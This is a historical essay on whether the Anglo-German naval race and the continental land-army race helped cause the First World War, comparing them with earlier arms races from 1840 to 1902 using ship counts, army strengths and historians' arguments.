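Even when an arms race is slowing down, the losing side can have a motive for preventive war. Two German admirals expressed something like this motive. In October 1913 Tirpitz worried that Britain's lead and the shift of money to the army would defeat his whole fleet policy. His biographer Patrick Kelly reports that Tirpitz then added, fatalistically, that Germany might have to "roll the dice in a war". In May 1914 Capelle wrote that British superiority and the prospect of a distant blockade forced Germany to "throw all upon the offensive".

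Brose reads the remark as a sign that Capelle was thinking of a desperate gamble. It could also be about how to fight a war rather than when to start one.

Brose's ship counts allow a rough check on whether the outlook was really getting worse. In 1914–15 Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy had 29 modern capital ships, and Britain, France and Russia had 38. Completing the ships already laid down or budgeted for would bring the totals to 44 and 57 in 1916–17. The gap would grow from 9 ships to 13, but the ratio would hardly change. Without Italy, which stayed out of the war in 1914, Germany and Austria-Hungary would fall from 66 to 60 percent of their opponents' strength. Germany would rise from 65 to 70 percent of Britain's strength.

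The naval outlook was therefore worsening only if Germany could not rely on Italy, and then mainly because of French and Russian ships. The Italian and Austro-Hungarian navies had a similar deadline in the Mediterranean. In 1913 they drew up a joint plan to defeat the French fleet and stop French troops from crossing from North Africa. They were confident it would work in 1914 or 1915, but no later, because France was due to complete its new dreadnoughts between 1915 and 1917.

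None of this shows that the naval balance influenced the German government in July 1914. Stevenson says only that German leaders "may have been encouraged" to risk war before the ratio moved further against them, and he finds that the race in land armies influenced the war's outbreak and timing more directly. Bönker accepts that the naval race did not cause the decision for war, but he argues that Germany's defeat in that race fed a panic among German elites about losing their place as a world power, and that this panic was a necessary condition for Germany's brinkmanship in July. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because fear of Russia's growing army could have produced much the same panic without the naval race.

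### How the race widened the war

The evidence that the naval race contributed to Britain's entry into the war is better than the evidence that it helped cause the outbreak. Stevenson calls the race a major reason why the British government and public accepted war with Germany. Grey had said in 1911 that "what really determines the foreign policy of this country is sea power". He and his assistant Sir Eyre Crowe applied this view in the crisis of 1914. They reasoned that if Britain stayed neutral, Germany could drive French ships from the sea. It might then become so powerful that the Royal Navy could no longer prevent it from dominating Europe and threatening Britain's position in the world.

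The race had also changed where the fleets were. After the Moroccan crisis of 1911, Britain planned to concentrate its battleships at home against Germany and withdrew the newest of its older-type battleships from the Mediterranean. France took the main responsibility for the Mediterranean, while Britain was to protect the Channel. Britain had still not promised to fight, but by 1914 staying neutral would have left France's northern coast exposed to the German fleet, partly because of an arrangement the British navy had helped to make.

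Britain had reasons to fight besides the naval race. The National Interest's *The Great War*, a review essay on two histories of the war, attributes British entry to Germany's war plan, which involved invading Belgium. British governments had also refused to promise neutrality in 1909 and 1912 because they did not want Germany to defeat France and Russia. They would probably have held that view even if Germany had built few battleships. A German army in control of the Channel coast would have endangered Britain in any case, but the second-largest modern fleet in Europe made the danger greater. The naval race is best seen as one of several causes of British entry, and nobody can say with confidence that Britain would have stayed out without it.

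British entry greatly affected the scale of the war. The same essay discusses Niall Ferguson's argument that Britain's intervention turned a European war that might have ended within a year into a long one that weakened or destroyed much of European society. Ferguson calls the decision to intervene the greatest error in modern history, because he thinks German leadership of Europe would have been benevolent. The reviewer disagrees, pointing out that Germany's war aims of September 1914 differed little from what Hitler imposed in 1940. They disagree about whether Britain was right to fight, but one can reject Ferguson's answer and still accept that British entry prolonged the war.

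The race contributed less directly to Turkey's entry into the war. The Admiralty seized the two dreadnoughts that British yards had just completed for Turkey, days before their Turkish crews could sail, to improve its chances in a North Sea battle. Turkey had negotiated an alliance with Germany in late July, but mainly as a shield against Russia, and most of its leaders did not want to fight the whole Entente. The seizure caused outrage in Constantinople. Cemal Pasha, one of the three most powerful men in the government, demanded the return of the £5 million Turkey had paid, and then of the ships.

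Germany offered to cover the loss of the dreadnoughts if Turkey entered the war, and let the battle cruiser *Goeben* and the light cruiser *Breslau* join the Turkish navy. In late October the two ships led an attack on Russia's Black Sea coast, which brought Turkey into the war against the Entente. Brose concludes that the loss of the dreadnoughts made it all but certain which side Turkey would take if it fought, but he does not claim that the loss made Turkey fight.

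## Did the race in land armies bring the war on?

The race between the continental armies did more than the naval race to bring on the war, and it helps explain why the war came in the summer of 1914. German leaders thought they had a fair chance against France and Russia then, but expected that chance to be gone by 1916 or 1917. This gave them a reason to risk war at once, though it did not force them to, and historians disagree about whether it was their main reason.

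Between 1908 and 1913, Europe's six great powers increased their military spending by about 50 percent, according to Stevenson. They still spent a much smaller share of national income than states did in the late 1930s, but the increase was large by nineteenth-century standards. He attributes most of it to armies, because the Anglo-German naval race was slowing. Britain held its army spending steady and Italy was paying for a war in Libya, so the main rivals on land were Germany and Austria-Hungary (the "Central Powers") on one side and France and Russia on the other.

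### A race for trained men and speed

Historians disagree about how much technology contributed to this race. Brose, who described the "quiet" competition in guns and aircraft, thinks technology drove the whole build-up. Stevenson thinks it was central at sea but marginal on land. The armies had adopted magazine rifles from the late 1880s and quick-firing field guns from the late 1890s, and had largely finished re-equipping by 1910. Machine guns and aircraft were coming into service, but equipment probably accounted for less than a quarter of continental army budgets. The two views partly apply to different years. Until 1911 German army spending rose while the army hardly grew, but after 1911 the number of men rose sharply too.

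A government could enlarge a conscript army by calling up a larger share of each year's young men or by keeping each man in uniform for longer. Either change also produced more trained reservists in later years. When war threatened, the army had to mobilize by recalling reservists and bringing units up to war strength. Trains then carried the units to the area where they would begin the campaign. An army that completed both stages quickly could fight its first battles before its enemy was ready.

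Speed was especially important to Germany because its generals expected to fight on two fronts. They planned to send most of the army through Belgium into France, then turn against Russia. The plan depended on Russia being slow, because every day Russia saved in mobilizing or moving its troops left Germany less time to defeat France.

### From the Russian reform to the Great Programme

In the first decade of the century, all four governments had reasons to leave their armies much as they were. The German War Ministry feared that a larger army would take in poorer recruits and become less reliable against unrest at home. Hungarian politicians blocked increases in Austria-Hungary. France cut its term of service from three years to two in 1905. Russia lost a war to Japan and then had four years of poor harvests. Its weakness made it harder for generals in Berlin and Vienna to argue for more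 troops.

Russia's recovery ended this lull. Good harvests after 1909 raised the government's revenue, and in 1910 it reorganized the army. Stevenson thinks this reform is the best candidate for the start of the race. A new territorial system allowed the army to reach war strength faster. But Russia also moved troops back from its exposed Polish frontier, and its 1910 war plan was cautious and defensive. The reformers wanted an army that could operate more efficiently in any direction, not one aimed at Germany. Berlin and Vienna, however, focused on the faster mobilization. This part of the race fits the security dilemma better than Tirpitz's fleet does.

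The later steps followed diplomatic crises. After the second Moroccan crisis of 1911, Germany and Austria-Hungary each passed an army law in 1912. That autumn the First Balkan War made Serbia and Montenegro, which Russia supported, a greater threat to Austria-Hungary's southern border. Russia added 350,000 men to its standing army by keeping its oldest conscripts in uniform instead of sending them home. By early 1913 the armies of Europe had nearly 750,000 more men under arms than normal in peacetime.

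Germany reacted to the Balkan crisis with a second army law in 1913. The two German laws together added 166,000 troops, according to Echevarria (2015), *Strategy and Arms Races*. France replied by restoring three-year service. In December 1913 France and Russia agreed to build railways that would carry Russian divisions to the front up to 30 percent faster by 1917–18. Russia's "Great Programme" for enlarging its army came last. Brose dates it to June 1914, but Stevenson notes that the Russian legislature gave its final approval on 7 July, nine days after the assassination at Sarajevo.

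War plans changed too. In 1912 Russia replaced its defensive plan with one for invading Germany and Austria-Hungary at the same time, and the French plan of 1913–14 called for a headlong offensive into Germany. By then German generals' fears were based on more than a misreading of Russian intentions, although their own plan had long required an invasion of France.

Echevarria argues that the arms race was more an effect than a cause. Governments used build-ups to deter and intimidate their rivals, and in his view Germany's army laws were at least as much a reaction to a run of diplomatic defeats as to Russia's recovery. The government files that Stevenson used support part of this, showing that governments wanted larger armies to deter an attack and to do better in the next crisis, as well as to win a war if one came. But a build-up that resulted from one crisis could become a cause in the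 next. Germany's humiliation over Morocco contributed to its army laws, the second law led France to extend military service, and that extension affected German calculations in July 1914.

### Why 1914 looked better than 1917

German generals could feel strong and threatened at the same time. Adding up each side's peacetime army strengths from Brose's survey for 1914-1918-online shows why.

| Year | Germany and Austria-Hungary | France and Russia | First total as a share of the second |
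|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 985,000 | 1,611,000 | 61% |
| 1911 | 966,000 | 1,939,000 | 50% |
| 1914 | 1,305,000 | 2,150,000 | 61% |
| 1917, with Russia's programme complete | 1,305,000 | 2,735,000 | 48% |

The 1914 row uses Russia's 1913 strength, and the last row assumes the other three armies stay the same size. The totals leave out reservists and include Russian troops in Asia, so they are only a rough guide.

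In 1908 Russia was still recovering from its defeat by Japan, and the Central Powers were unusually secure. By 1914 their new army laws had restored the ratio of 1908, but the Russian programme was going to push it below the level of 1911. The Central Powers' army spending rose from 70 percent of France and Russia's in 1912 to 94 percent in 1913. German army spending rose by half that year.

The quality of the armies also favoured Germany in 1914. In March Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that the army had already carried out most of the 1913 law. France's three-year law had weakened its army in the short term. The army had called up two year groups of conscripts at once in the autumn of 1913, so two-thirds of its men were new recruits. France also lacked a good modern rifle and had 104 heavy field guns of its main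 type, compared with Germany's 400, though the German guns had to cover two fronts.

These advantages were temporary. By 1916 the French reforms would be taking effect. Belgium's 1913 army law would strengthen the garrisons of Liège and Namur, fortresses that Germany needed to capture quickly. The Russian railways and the Great Programme would follow in 1917–18.

Germany could not easily repeat its army expansion of 1913. It had paid for that year's army law with a one-off tax on wealth, which needed Socialist votes to pass the Reichstag, the German parliament. Moltke wanted another increase, but by May 1914 it was clear that the Reichstag would refuse. The left opposed further taxes on consumption, and the right was still protesting against the tax on wealth.

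In *Public Finance and National Security*, Ferguson (1994) treats this limit on German spending as a root cause of the war. He argues that Germany's economy could have supported a much larger army, but Prussian Conservatives and defenders of the federal states' rights restricted how much revenue the central government could raise. German leaders therefore concluded that they could not win the arms race, and chose war while they still had a chance. Ferguson accepts the paradoxical implication that higher German spending might have made war less likely.

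The first part of this argument is persuasive, and Stevenson also thinks that Germany and Austria-Hungary would have struggled more than their opponents to finance further rounds. The paradox is more doubtful. The German increase of 1913 narrowed the gap in spending dramatically, but it also prompted France to extend military service. A larger German army might have given Germany a few more years of confidence, or it might have provoked another French and Russian response.

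German leaders discussed attacking before their position worsened. In May 1914 Moltke told Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, his Austro-Hungarian counterpart, that "To wait any longer meant a diminishing of our chances". He repeated the argument to Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary. Jagow's notes, reprinted in a German e-book from LZT Thüringen, record Moltke suggesting that Germany should direct its policy towards bringing about a war soon. On 21 June Wilhelm II, the German emperor, echoed this analysis to the banker Max Warburg. During the July crisis the Saxon military attaché in Berlin reported Moltke as saying that such a favourable situation would never return. After the war Bethmann Hollweg admitted that "in a way it was a preventative war".

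Some of these witnesses had reasons to exaggerate. Moltke was asking for more troops, and Bethmann Hollweg's admission put much of the responsibility on the generals who had advised him. But Conrad had no say over the German army budget, and Moltke spoke to him weeks before the archduke was assassinated. So Moltke, at least, did not invent the wish to fight soon as an excuse during the crisis.

Ferguson calls Moltke's proposal a "pre-emptive" strike, but the motive was preventive, because Moltke was worried about the military balance in 1917 and did not think Russia was about to attack. Events in the last days of peace support this reading. German intelligence noticed that Russia had begun its "Period Preparatory to War", measures to speed up a later mobilization. But the German government let Russia mobilize first, on 30 July, because it wanted Germans to see the war as defensive. Mulligan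 (2016), in *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, observes that governments gave up the military advantage of a sudden strike for this political purpose. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, kept his troops ten kilometres behind the border for the same reason.

### Why France and Russia stood firm

A German wish to fight soon would not have been enough to cause war if France and Russia had backed down, as each had done before. In 1905 the French premier dismissed his foreign minister rather than resist German demands over Morocco, and Russia gave way over Bosnia in 1909.

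By 1911–12 French staff officers were growing confident that France and Russia could win such a war, and told the Russians so. In July 1914 Russia's war and navy ministers supported a firm policy and were even enthusiastic about fighting. Stevenson adds that Poincaré may have feared that the newly elected French parliament would weaken the three-year law that autumn. If so, France also had a small window of opportunity.

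Earlier crises had therefore ended peacefully partly because one side was too weak to fight. Under the deterrence model, France and Russia were right to rearm, because it made them better able to resist threats. But rearming also removed the weakness that had led them to give way. In July 1914 neither side thought its position was bad enough to force it to back down, and the German side expected its position to get worse.

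Austria-Hungary was thinking more locally, about Serbia. Serbia's army had used up much of its ammunition in the Balkan Wars and was urgently looking for rifles in the spring of 1914, so it was a good time to attack. Even Conrad, who was extremely eager for war, recognized that a European war would be a desperate gamble that Austria-Hungary could attempt only with German backing, which it received.

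Stevenson concludes that the arms race and the accompanying shift in the military balance were "a necessary precondition" for the war and critical to its timing, but nowhere near a sufficient explanation. Herrmann (1996), in *The Arming of Europe and the Making of the First World War*, similarly argues that military competition made war a far more likely result of the July crisis than it would have been ten years earlier. In his account, the change in how statesmen judged their neighbours' strength upset the European balance. McTague (1998), in *The Land Arms Race and World War I*, a review of books by both historians, points out that Herrmann focuses mostly on soldiers and leaves the leading politicians in the background. That is a serious gap, because politicians had to approve the decisions of July.

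There is better evidence that the race affected the timing of the war than that it was necessary for the war. German officials explicitly compared fighting in 1914 with fighting two or three years later, which is direct evidence that the changing balance influenced when they wanted to act. Whether the race was necessary depends on what Germany and Russia would have done if the armies had stayed as they were in 1910. Russia might have backed down again, or Germany might have felt secure enough to restrain Austria-Hungary. Both are plausible, but no document can confirm either.

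### Did German ambitions come first?

Fritz Fischer gave German aims far more weight than the arms race. As Mulligan summarizes his thesis, German leaders planned a war of aggression from December 1912, when the Kaiser held the meeting now called the War Council. They then enlarged the army and encouraged aggressive nationalism to prepare for it. Fischer thought they were anxious about the empire's stability at home and abroad, but that they had caused much of the trouble themselves by blocking constitutional reform and isolating Germany with threats over Morocco and the Balkans. If he was right, the German army law of 1913 was a step towards a war that leaders already wanted, and the arms race explains little beyond their choice of date.

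Conservative historians, led by Gerhard Ritter, replied that many of Fischer's documents could be read differently. The Kaiser's marginal notes on official papers, for example, might show a plan for war or just his impulsive temperament. Ritter also thought Germany was anxious because it really was isolated after Britain's 1907 agreement with Russia. Fischer's interpretation had become orthodox by the 1970s, but historians still disagree about the War Council.

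Germany's plans for the years after 1914 are evidence against the view that its leaders had already decided on war. Stevenson finds that in the spring of 1914 they were still considering new railways, fortresses and larger call-ups to preserve their military advantage. A government that had already decided to go to war that summer would have had little use for projects that took years to build. Stevenson accepts that German leaders had regarded a deliberately provoked war as an option since at least 1912, but he does not think the evidence proves that they rearmed in order to start one. The evidence also shows that they had peaceful alternatives when the crisis came.

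In the lecture notes *Origins of World War I, Part II*, the political scientist Van Evera summarizes the Fischer school as holding that Germany wanted the war "and/or" that German actions caused it. The two claims need different evidence. A government that fears decline can deliberately start a war without having long planned to dominate Europe. An arms-race explanation is compatible with Germany bearing a large share of the blame, and Brose thinks that Germany's share increases when 1914 is viewed in terms of armaments.

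### Did the generals expect an easy victory?

Machine guns, repeating rifles and accurate artillery gave defenders a great advantage, as the war soon showed, yet all the continental armies planned to attack. In *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984), Van Evera argues that a mistaken faith in attack was a principal cause of the war. Governments that believe conquest is easy feel less secure and react more strongly to each other's moves. They also keep more military secrets, which makes it harder for rivals to judge one another. The belief would also have made Germany's temporary lead seem more valuable, because a short period of superiority is most useful to a state that expects to win quickly. In *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), Jack Snyder traces the preference for attack to the interests and habits of general staffs, which civilian leaders did too little to check.

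Lieber's *The New History of World War I* (2007) challenges this account. He argues that German leaders went to war to dominate the continent, knowing that the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. In his view, they neither misunderstood modern weapons nor attacked because they feared that their enemies would move first. Lieber relies heavily on the historian Stig Förster, who found that senior German officers expected massive battles of attrition if they did not win quickly. Germany also decided not to invade the Netherlands so that it could keep trading through a neutral neighbour, which Lieber treats as preparation for a long war.

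German officers did not all agree, however. 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* describes Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, as convinced that Germany could defeat France within weeks, while others in the military leadership disputed this. Moltke had doubts and came to expect a long war. Lieber's objection is therefore stronger for Moltke, who was chief of staff in 1914, than for the German command as a whole.

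The National Interest offers a way to reconcile these findings. Most professional soldiers understood the power of the defensive, but they also thought no economy could survive a long war. They saw no way to win a long war, so they planned to win a short one, which required attacking. On this reading, armies chose the offensive because the alternative seemed worse, even if they had little confidence it would succeed.

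Lieber's evidence thus weakens the idea of a cult of the offensive more than the idea of a German window. Moltke could favor war in 1914 without expecting an easy victory, provided he believed Germany's chances would be worse in 1917. He told Jagow that Germany could still "more or less pass the test". Lieber himself says that civilian leaders shared the army's belief that war was inevitable and that 1914 offered Germany its best chance. He disagrees with Van Evera and Snyder mainly over whether Germany sought security or domination. Snyder and Lieber (2008) continued that dispute in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*.

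The German reasoning depended on the belief that war was inevitable, because a state has much less reason to fight now if it may never have to fight at all. Holger Afflerbach has questioned whether leaders generally held this belief. According to Mulligan, Afflerbach and Friedrich Kießling found that people before 1914 also thought a great war improbable. Historians influenced by the peaceful end of the Cold War had begun to ask why the great powers had avoided fighting one another for more than four decades before the war. Afflerbach and Stevenson edited a collection on the question, *An Improbable War?*, in 2007. A HistoryNet essay takes the contrary view that the occasion for the war surprised Europeans, but war itself did not.

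Contemporaries could have held both expectations at different times, or disagreed among themselves. If war was improbable in early 1914, Grey was wrong to claim later that the arms race had made it inevitable. The race could still have made a particular crisis much more dangerous. A small group in Berlin could decide whether to support Austria-Hungary, so the views of Moltke and the officials he persuaded could matter even if they were not typical of European opinion.

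### Could a gradual race turn dangerous?

The land race, if it existed at all, looked harmless from 1904 to 1911, and a forecast of the next three years based on that period would have been badly wrong.

Whether this counts as a gradual race with a dangerous final phase depends on when the race began. Stevenson starts it with the Russian reform of 1910, and Herrmann starts it in 1912. On those dates, war came two to four years after the start of a sudden competition, which fits Samuel Huntington's idea that arms races are most dangerous in their early stages. If the race includes the slow development of the previous decade, the danger came at the end. Either way, the slow years gave little indication of what followed.

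Conscription also created a delay that made the final phase more dangerous. A parliament could change the term of service in a few months, but training the additional men took years. The laws were public, so rival general staffs could estimate when they would take effect. The reform could even weaken the army in the meantime, as the French law did. Measures that France and Russia intended partly as deterrents for 1917 therefore gave Germany a reason to attack in 1914.

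Armies could count an opponent's men and predict when a railway would open much more accurately than they could judge how well the opponent would fight. They followed one another through attachés, official papers, newspapers and spies, but McTague, summarizing Herrmann, says their assessments relied heavily on national stereotypes. Officers across Europe considered the French brilliant but disorganized and the Germans organized but rigid.

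Better information about army quality might have made German leaders more or less fearful of Russia. But a state that expects a rival to overtake it does not always attack. German generals had similar fears in the late 1880s, and Bismarck refused to act on them.

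## Why did other arms races end without war?

Seven of the twelve completed arms races on a well-known list ended without war. Some stopped because one side could not catch up, others because the rivals ran short of money and settled their quarrel. In the case most like 1914, the land race of 1887–93, Germany's leading general wanted to attack before his country's position got worse, but the chancellor refused.

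### A list of thirteen races

Huntington (1958) compiled the list in *Arms Races* to learn when arms races lead to war and when they replace it. He defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. This definition excludes build-ups that don't respond to a rival, such as the growth of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s. He also denied that an arms race could be "general", and saw any apparent example as several two-sided quarrels happening at once.

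Huntington gave only the rivals, the type of force and the dates. The Federation of American Scientists, which reprinted his essay in 1987, added the last two columns below, drawing on Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others.

| Rivals | Forces | Dates | Competition in | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Britain | Naval | 1840–66 | Numbers, then technology | Petered out |
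| France and Germany | Land | 1874–94 | Numbers | Petered out |
| Britain against France and Russia | Naval | 1884–1904 | Numbers | Petered out |
| Argentina and Chile | Naval | 1890–1902 | Both | Agreement |
| Britain and Germany | Naval | 1898–1912 | Numbers, then technology | Petered out |
| France and Germany | Land | 1911–14 | Numbers | First World War |
| Britain and the United States | Naval | 1916–30 | Both, then numbers | Agreement |
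| Japan and the United States | Naval | 1916–22 | Both | Agreement |
| France and Germany | Land | 1934–39 | Numbers | Second World War |
| Soviet Union and Germany | Land | 1934–41 | Numbers | Second World War |
| Germany and Britain | Air | 1934–39 | Both | Second World War |
| United States and Japan | Naval | 1934–41 | Numbers | Second World War |
| Soviet Union and United States | Nuclear | From 1946 | Mainly technology | Unfinished in 1987 |

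By these dates, the five races that ended in war lasted on average a little over five years, the three that ended in agreement about eleven, and the four that petered out twenty. This seems to support Huntington's claim that war becomes less likely the longer a race goes on.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The list counts one war four times, so it contains only two separate wars. War also cuts races short, so races that end in war would tend to be shorter even if the danger never fell. If a race would otherwise last twenty years, and war were equally likely to interrupt it in any year, the interrupted races would average only nine or ten years.

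The averages also depend on the dates chosen for each race. The list ends the Anglo-German race in 1912, two years before Britain and Germany went to war. It splits the Franco-German competition into separate races, with a gap from 1894 to 1911, and also splits the American–Japanese competition. Joining the pieces would turn two of the peaceful endings into pauses in long races that ended in war. The list also leaves out the race between France and Prussia that preceded their war of 1870.

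### Why the opening might be the most dangerous phase

Huntington reasoned that a race begins when one state, usually the weaker, grows dissatisfied with the military balance and tries to reach parity or superiority. Its rival can seek allies or immediately build up its own forces, neither of which has to lead to war. It can also attack while it is still ahead, or do nothing.

Doing nothing is dangerous because it lets the challenger succeed. The other state then notices how weak it has become and arms frantically. The challenger sees this as preparation for war and may decide to fight while it still has its gains. Huntington put the late British and French response to Hitler in this category. He saw the race of 1911–14 as a slightly different example, in which Germany had thought its army unbeatable after 1893, turned to building a navy, and suddenly realized in 1911 that it had fallen behind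 on land.

If the rivals get through this phase, each comes to expect the other's regular increases, and the balance settles somewhere between the old ratio and the challenger's goal. With time, the losing side can also accept defeat, as long as its vital interests are safe. In the mid-1860s, for example, France stopped challenging Britain's three-to-two naval lead.

Huntington also thought that war becomes more likely just before military superiority passes from one side to the other. He discussed this as part of the opening phase, but superiority can shift at any stage of a race.

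### Why numbers might be more dangerous than technology

Huntington compared a race in numbers to a marathon. The state with more resources and determination eventually builds a lead its rival cannot close, so a state that is about to lose has a reason to fight first. A race in technology is more like a series of sprints, because each new weapon reduces the value of the old stockpiles and makes the rivals nearly equal again.

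He did not expect either side to keep an invention to itself. Separate teams working on the same problem tend to find the same answer at about the same time, and a new weapon takes years to produce in quantity. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and its first hydrogen bomb only ten months after the American one.

He also argued that a race in numbers burdens the public, because it takes more money and more young men every year. Governments stir up hostility towards the rival to justify the burden, and the public may eventually prefer war to continued strain. A race in technology need not cost more each year, because new weapons replace old ones. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while ironclads (warships with iron armour) were replacing wooden ships.

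He also cited a fall in British spending from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, after the introduction of the *Dreadnought*. That example is unconvincing because the fall began before Britain had built the ship, and by 1913 spending had risen well above its 1903–04 level.

The ironclad race supports his theory better. In May 1861 France had 15 ironclads built or under construction, and Britain had 7. France was equal or ahead until 1865, but by 1866 Britain led by 19 to 13. The lead changed hands twice without a war, although Britain went through an invasion panic in 1859–61.

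Huntington's two main claims are hard to reconcile, however. He wrote that rapid innovation makes arms races "always beginning, never ending", but he also thought the beginning was the most dangerous part. Frequent new starts should then bring frequent danger, unless the equality they create is enough to offset it. In 1987 Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, raised the related objection that the Soviet Union might win one of the sprints and its leaders might not wait for the West to catch up.

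By the federation's labels, four of the six races in numbers alone ended in war, compared with one of the six that also involved technology. But those five races ended in just two wars. None of the twelve finished races was mainly technological, so Huntington had no finished example of the kind of race he recommended to the United States and the Soviet Union.

### The land race of 1887–93

The race of 1887–93 is a better test, because it had much in common with the land race before 1914. It began during two diplomatic crises. The French war minister, General Georges-Ernest Boulanger, hinted in speeches at a war of revenge against Germany, while Russia and Austria-Hungary were quarrelling over Bulgaria.

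Germany passed army laws in 1887, 1888, 1890 and 1893, and France and Austria-Hungary each passed one in 1889. According to Stevenson, the German army budget doubled between 1886–87 and 1893–94, and the army's peacetime strength rose from 427,000 to 557,000 men. Russia had no parliament to pass such laws, but it increased its garrison in Poland from 227,000 men in 1883 to 610,000 in 1893. All the armies also bought repeating rifles that used smokeless powder, which fired further and faster without giving away the soldier's position.

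German commanders feared that their rivals would overtake them. Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, chief of the General Staff and uncle of the Moltke who held the post in 1914, urged a preventive war against France in 1875 and against Russia in 1887. Chancellor Bismarck overruled him both times, with the emperor's support. In the winter of 1887–88 Bismarck was almost completely isolated, but he still refused to go to war, arguing that rearmament could keep the peace.

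A quick victory also looked unlikely. New fortresses seemed to rule out another rapid invasion of France, and the German General Staff increasingly doubted that it could beat Russia quickly. By 1890 Moltke was saying publicly that quick victories over major powers might no longer be possible. The later plan to attack through Belgium entered the army's deployment schedules only after 1905.

France and Russia were fairly easy to deter. Boulanger's movement collapsed in 1889. France had a much lower birth rate than Germany and was close to the limit of what its voters would accept, so its military spending grew more slowly in the 1890s. Russia kept increasing its spending but directed much of the extra money towards Asia. In 1897 it agreed with Austria-Hungary to respect the status quo in the Balkans, and the region had no major crisis for another decade.

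It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most. Doubts about a quick victory did not stop Moltke from asking for war in 1887, so Bismarck's refusal was probably decisive that year. But Bismarck's caution cannot explain the whole outcome, because Leo von Caprivi, who succeeded him in 1890, also chose to arm rather than attack. By then the crises had faded, and Caprivi saw no imminent danger of war.

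Stevenson describes the result as relative stability at a higher level of armaments. But the French and Russian general staffs thought Caprivi's army law of 1893 made Germany better able to attack, and Russia responded by agreeing to a military convention with France as well as an alliance. German rearmament helped to keep the peace in the 1890s, but it also strengthened the Franco-Russian partnership that the younger Moltke feared in 1914.

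### Why France and Prussia fought in 1870

Prussia defeated Austria within weeks in 1866, and the French emperor, Napoleon III, felt that his army could not have intervened in time. French officers estimated that Prussia had 1.2 million trained men and France only 288,000. Napoleon wanted to make all able-bodied men liable for service, but legislators and senior officers resisted, and the law of 1868 mainly strengthened the second-line troops. France had more success with equipment, issuing a million new rifles that were better than the Prussian ones.

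Prussia extended its conscription system to the rest of northern Germany, bought steel artillery from Krupp and improved its railways. The political quarrel was getting worse too. Napoleon III warned that he would treat Prussian expansion into southern Germany as a cause for war, and Bismarck intended to expand there.

In July 1870 the military chiefs of Prussia and France both thought it was a good time to fight. Prussia's Moltke preferred to fight immediately rather than wait while France found more men and modernized its weapons. The French war minister, Edmond Leboeuf, believed that his army had improved and feared that parliament would soon cut its budget. The French also hoped that early victories would bring Austria and Italy in on their side. Bismarck checked that the Prussian army was ready, then edited a report of a conversation between the Prussian king and the French ambassador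 so that France would take it as an insult. France declared war.

Both sides had misread the balance. The Germans outnumbered the French by two to one in the opening battles, and Stevenson judges that French rearmament had not significantly reduced Germany's advantage. The crossover that worried Moltke was therefore not close, but his fear of it still gave him a reason to favour war.

Moltke recommended war in both 1870 and 1887. Bismarck provoked it the first time and prevented it the second, probably because he had less to gain in 1887. In 1870 a war could bring southern Germany under Prussian leadership. By 1887 Germany already had that territory, and a war offered little beyond removing a possible future danger.

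### Two naval races that ended in a settlement

From 1884 to 1904 Britain competed at sea with France and Russia, mainly in the number of ships. The Naval Defence Act of 1889 adopted the "two-power standard", which required the Royal Navy to be as strong as the next two largest navies combined. In March 1894 the Radical MP William Randal Cremer attacked the "mad race of naval expenditures". Mahnken and colleagues identify this as the first use of the racing metaphor in the House of Commons.

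Britain clashed with France and Russia in Africa and East Asia during the 1890s, but it kept its lead at sea, so it never had to choose between fighting and falling behind. Its rivals also had to pay for armies to face Germany. The race ended with the Anglo-French settlement of 1904 and Russia's defeat by Japan.

France and Russia were spending money on ships, so they had less to spend on land against Germany. The peaceful end of the land race helped Germany feel secure enough by 1897–98 to begin its own naval challenge to Britain.

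Argentina and Chile came closer to war. They signed a boundary treaty in 1881, but the dispute resumed in the 1890s. *Our duty in the current times* (Manzano-Iturra, 2024) describes how it then became mixed up with nationalism and the arms race. *Adalides de la “paz armada” en Sudamérica* (Reyes, 2026) finds that nationalists in Argentina sometimes turned their agitation for war against their own rulers. Chile began with perhaps the strongest navy in the Americas, but Argentina pulled ahead by buying four armoured cruisers. An 1899 agreement to restrict further spending lasted two years.

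In 1901 Chile ordered two powerful battleships from Britain. That August Chile's president told the American minister that the country could no longer bear the burden and must "either make use of her armaments or reduce them". By one account, the Argentine war minister had an order for mobilization ready in February 1902. A few months later the two governments signed the Pacts of May, which limited their navies and sent the remaining boundary disputes to arbitration. They also implicitly agreed that Argentina would stay out of politics on the Pacific coast and Chile would stay out of disputes around the River Plate.

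Argentina and Chile sold or cancelled the ships they had on order and largely disarmed three others. *Venta de los blindados Constitucion y Libertad*, a study based largely on the papers of the London firm Antony Gibbs & Co., treats the sale of Chile's two battleships as part of this reduction. The Royal Navy bought them, and Japan bought two cruisers that Italian yards were building for Argentina. Giving up ships still in foreign yards was probably easier than disbanding troops at home.

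Huntington attributed the agreement to economic strain that fell about equally on both countries. He argued that a side that can easily afford to continue usually rejects proposals to stop. The strain could have led to war instead, as the Chilean president's remark suggests. The Pacts of May worked partly because they also dealt with the boundary and with each country's sphere of influence. But Brazil began a large naval building programme in 1904, which drew both countries into a new race.

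### What separated war from peace?

| Race | Speed | Competition in | Expected crossover | Offensive option | Political crisis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Prussia, 1866–70 | Sudden | Numbers and technology | Yes, though not close | Both sides expected to win | Severe in July 1870 | War |
| Britain against France and Russia at sea, 1884–1904 | Sustained | Mainly numbers | No, Britain kept its lead | No clear one for the weaker side | Repeated, mostly outside Europe | Political settlement |
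| European armies, 1887–93 | Gradual | Numbers, with new rifles | Yes, German generals feared it | No quick victory in sight | Severe in 1886–88, then faded | Peace with larger armies |
| Argentina and Chile, 1890–1902 | Sustained | Numbers and technology | Yes, Argentina overtook Chile | Unclear | Severe until 1902 | Arms limits and arbitration |
| European armies, 1910–14 | Sudden | Mainly numbers | Yes, by 1916–17 | Attack through Belgium | Severe in July 1914 | War |

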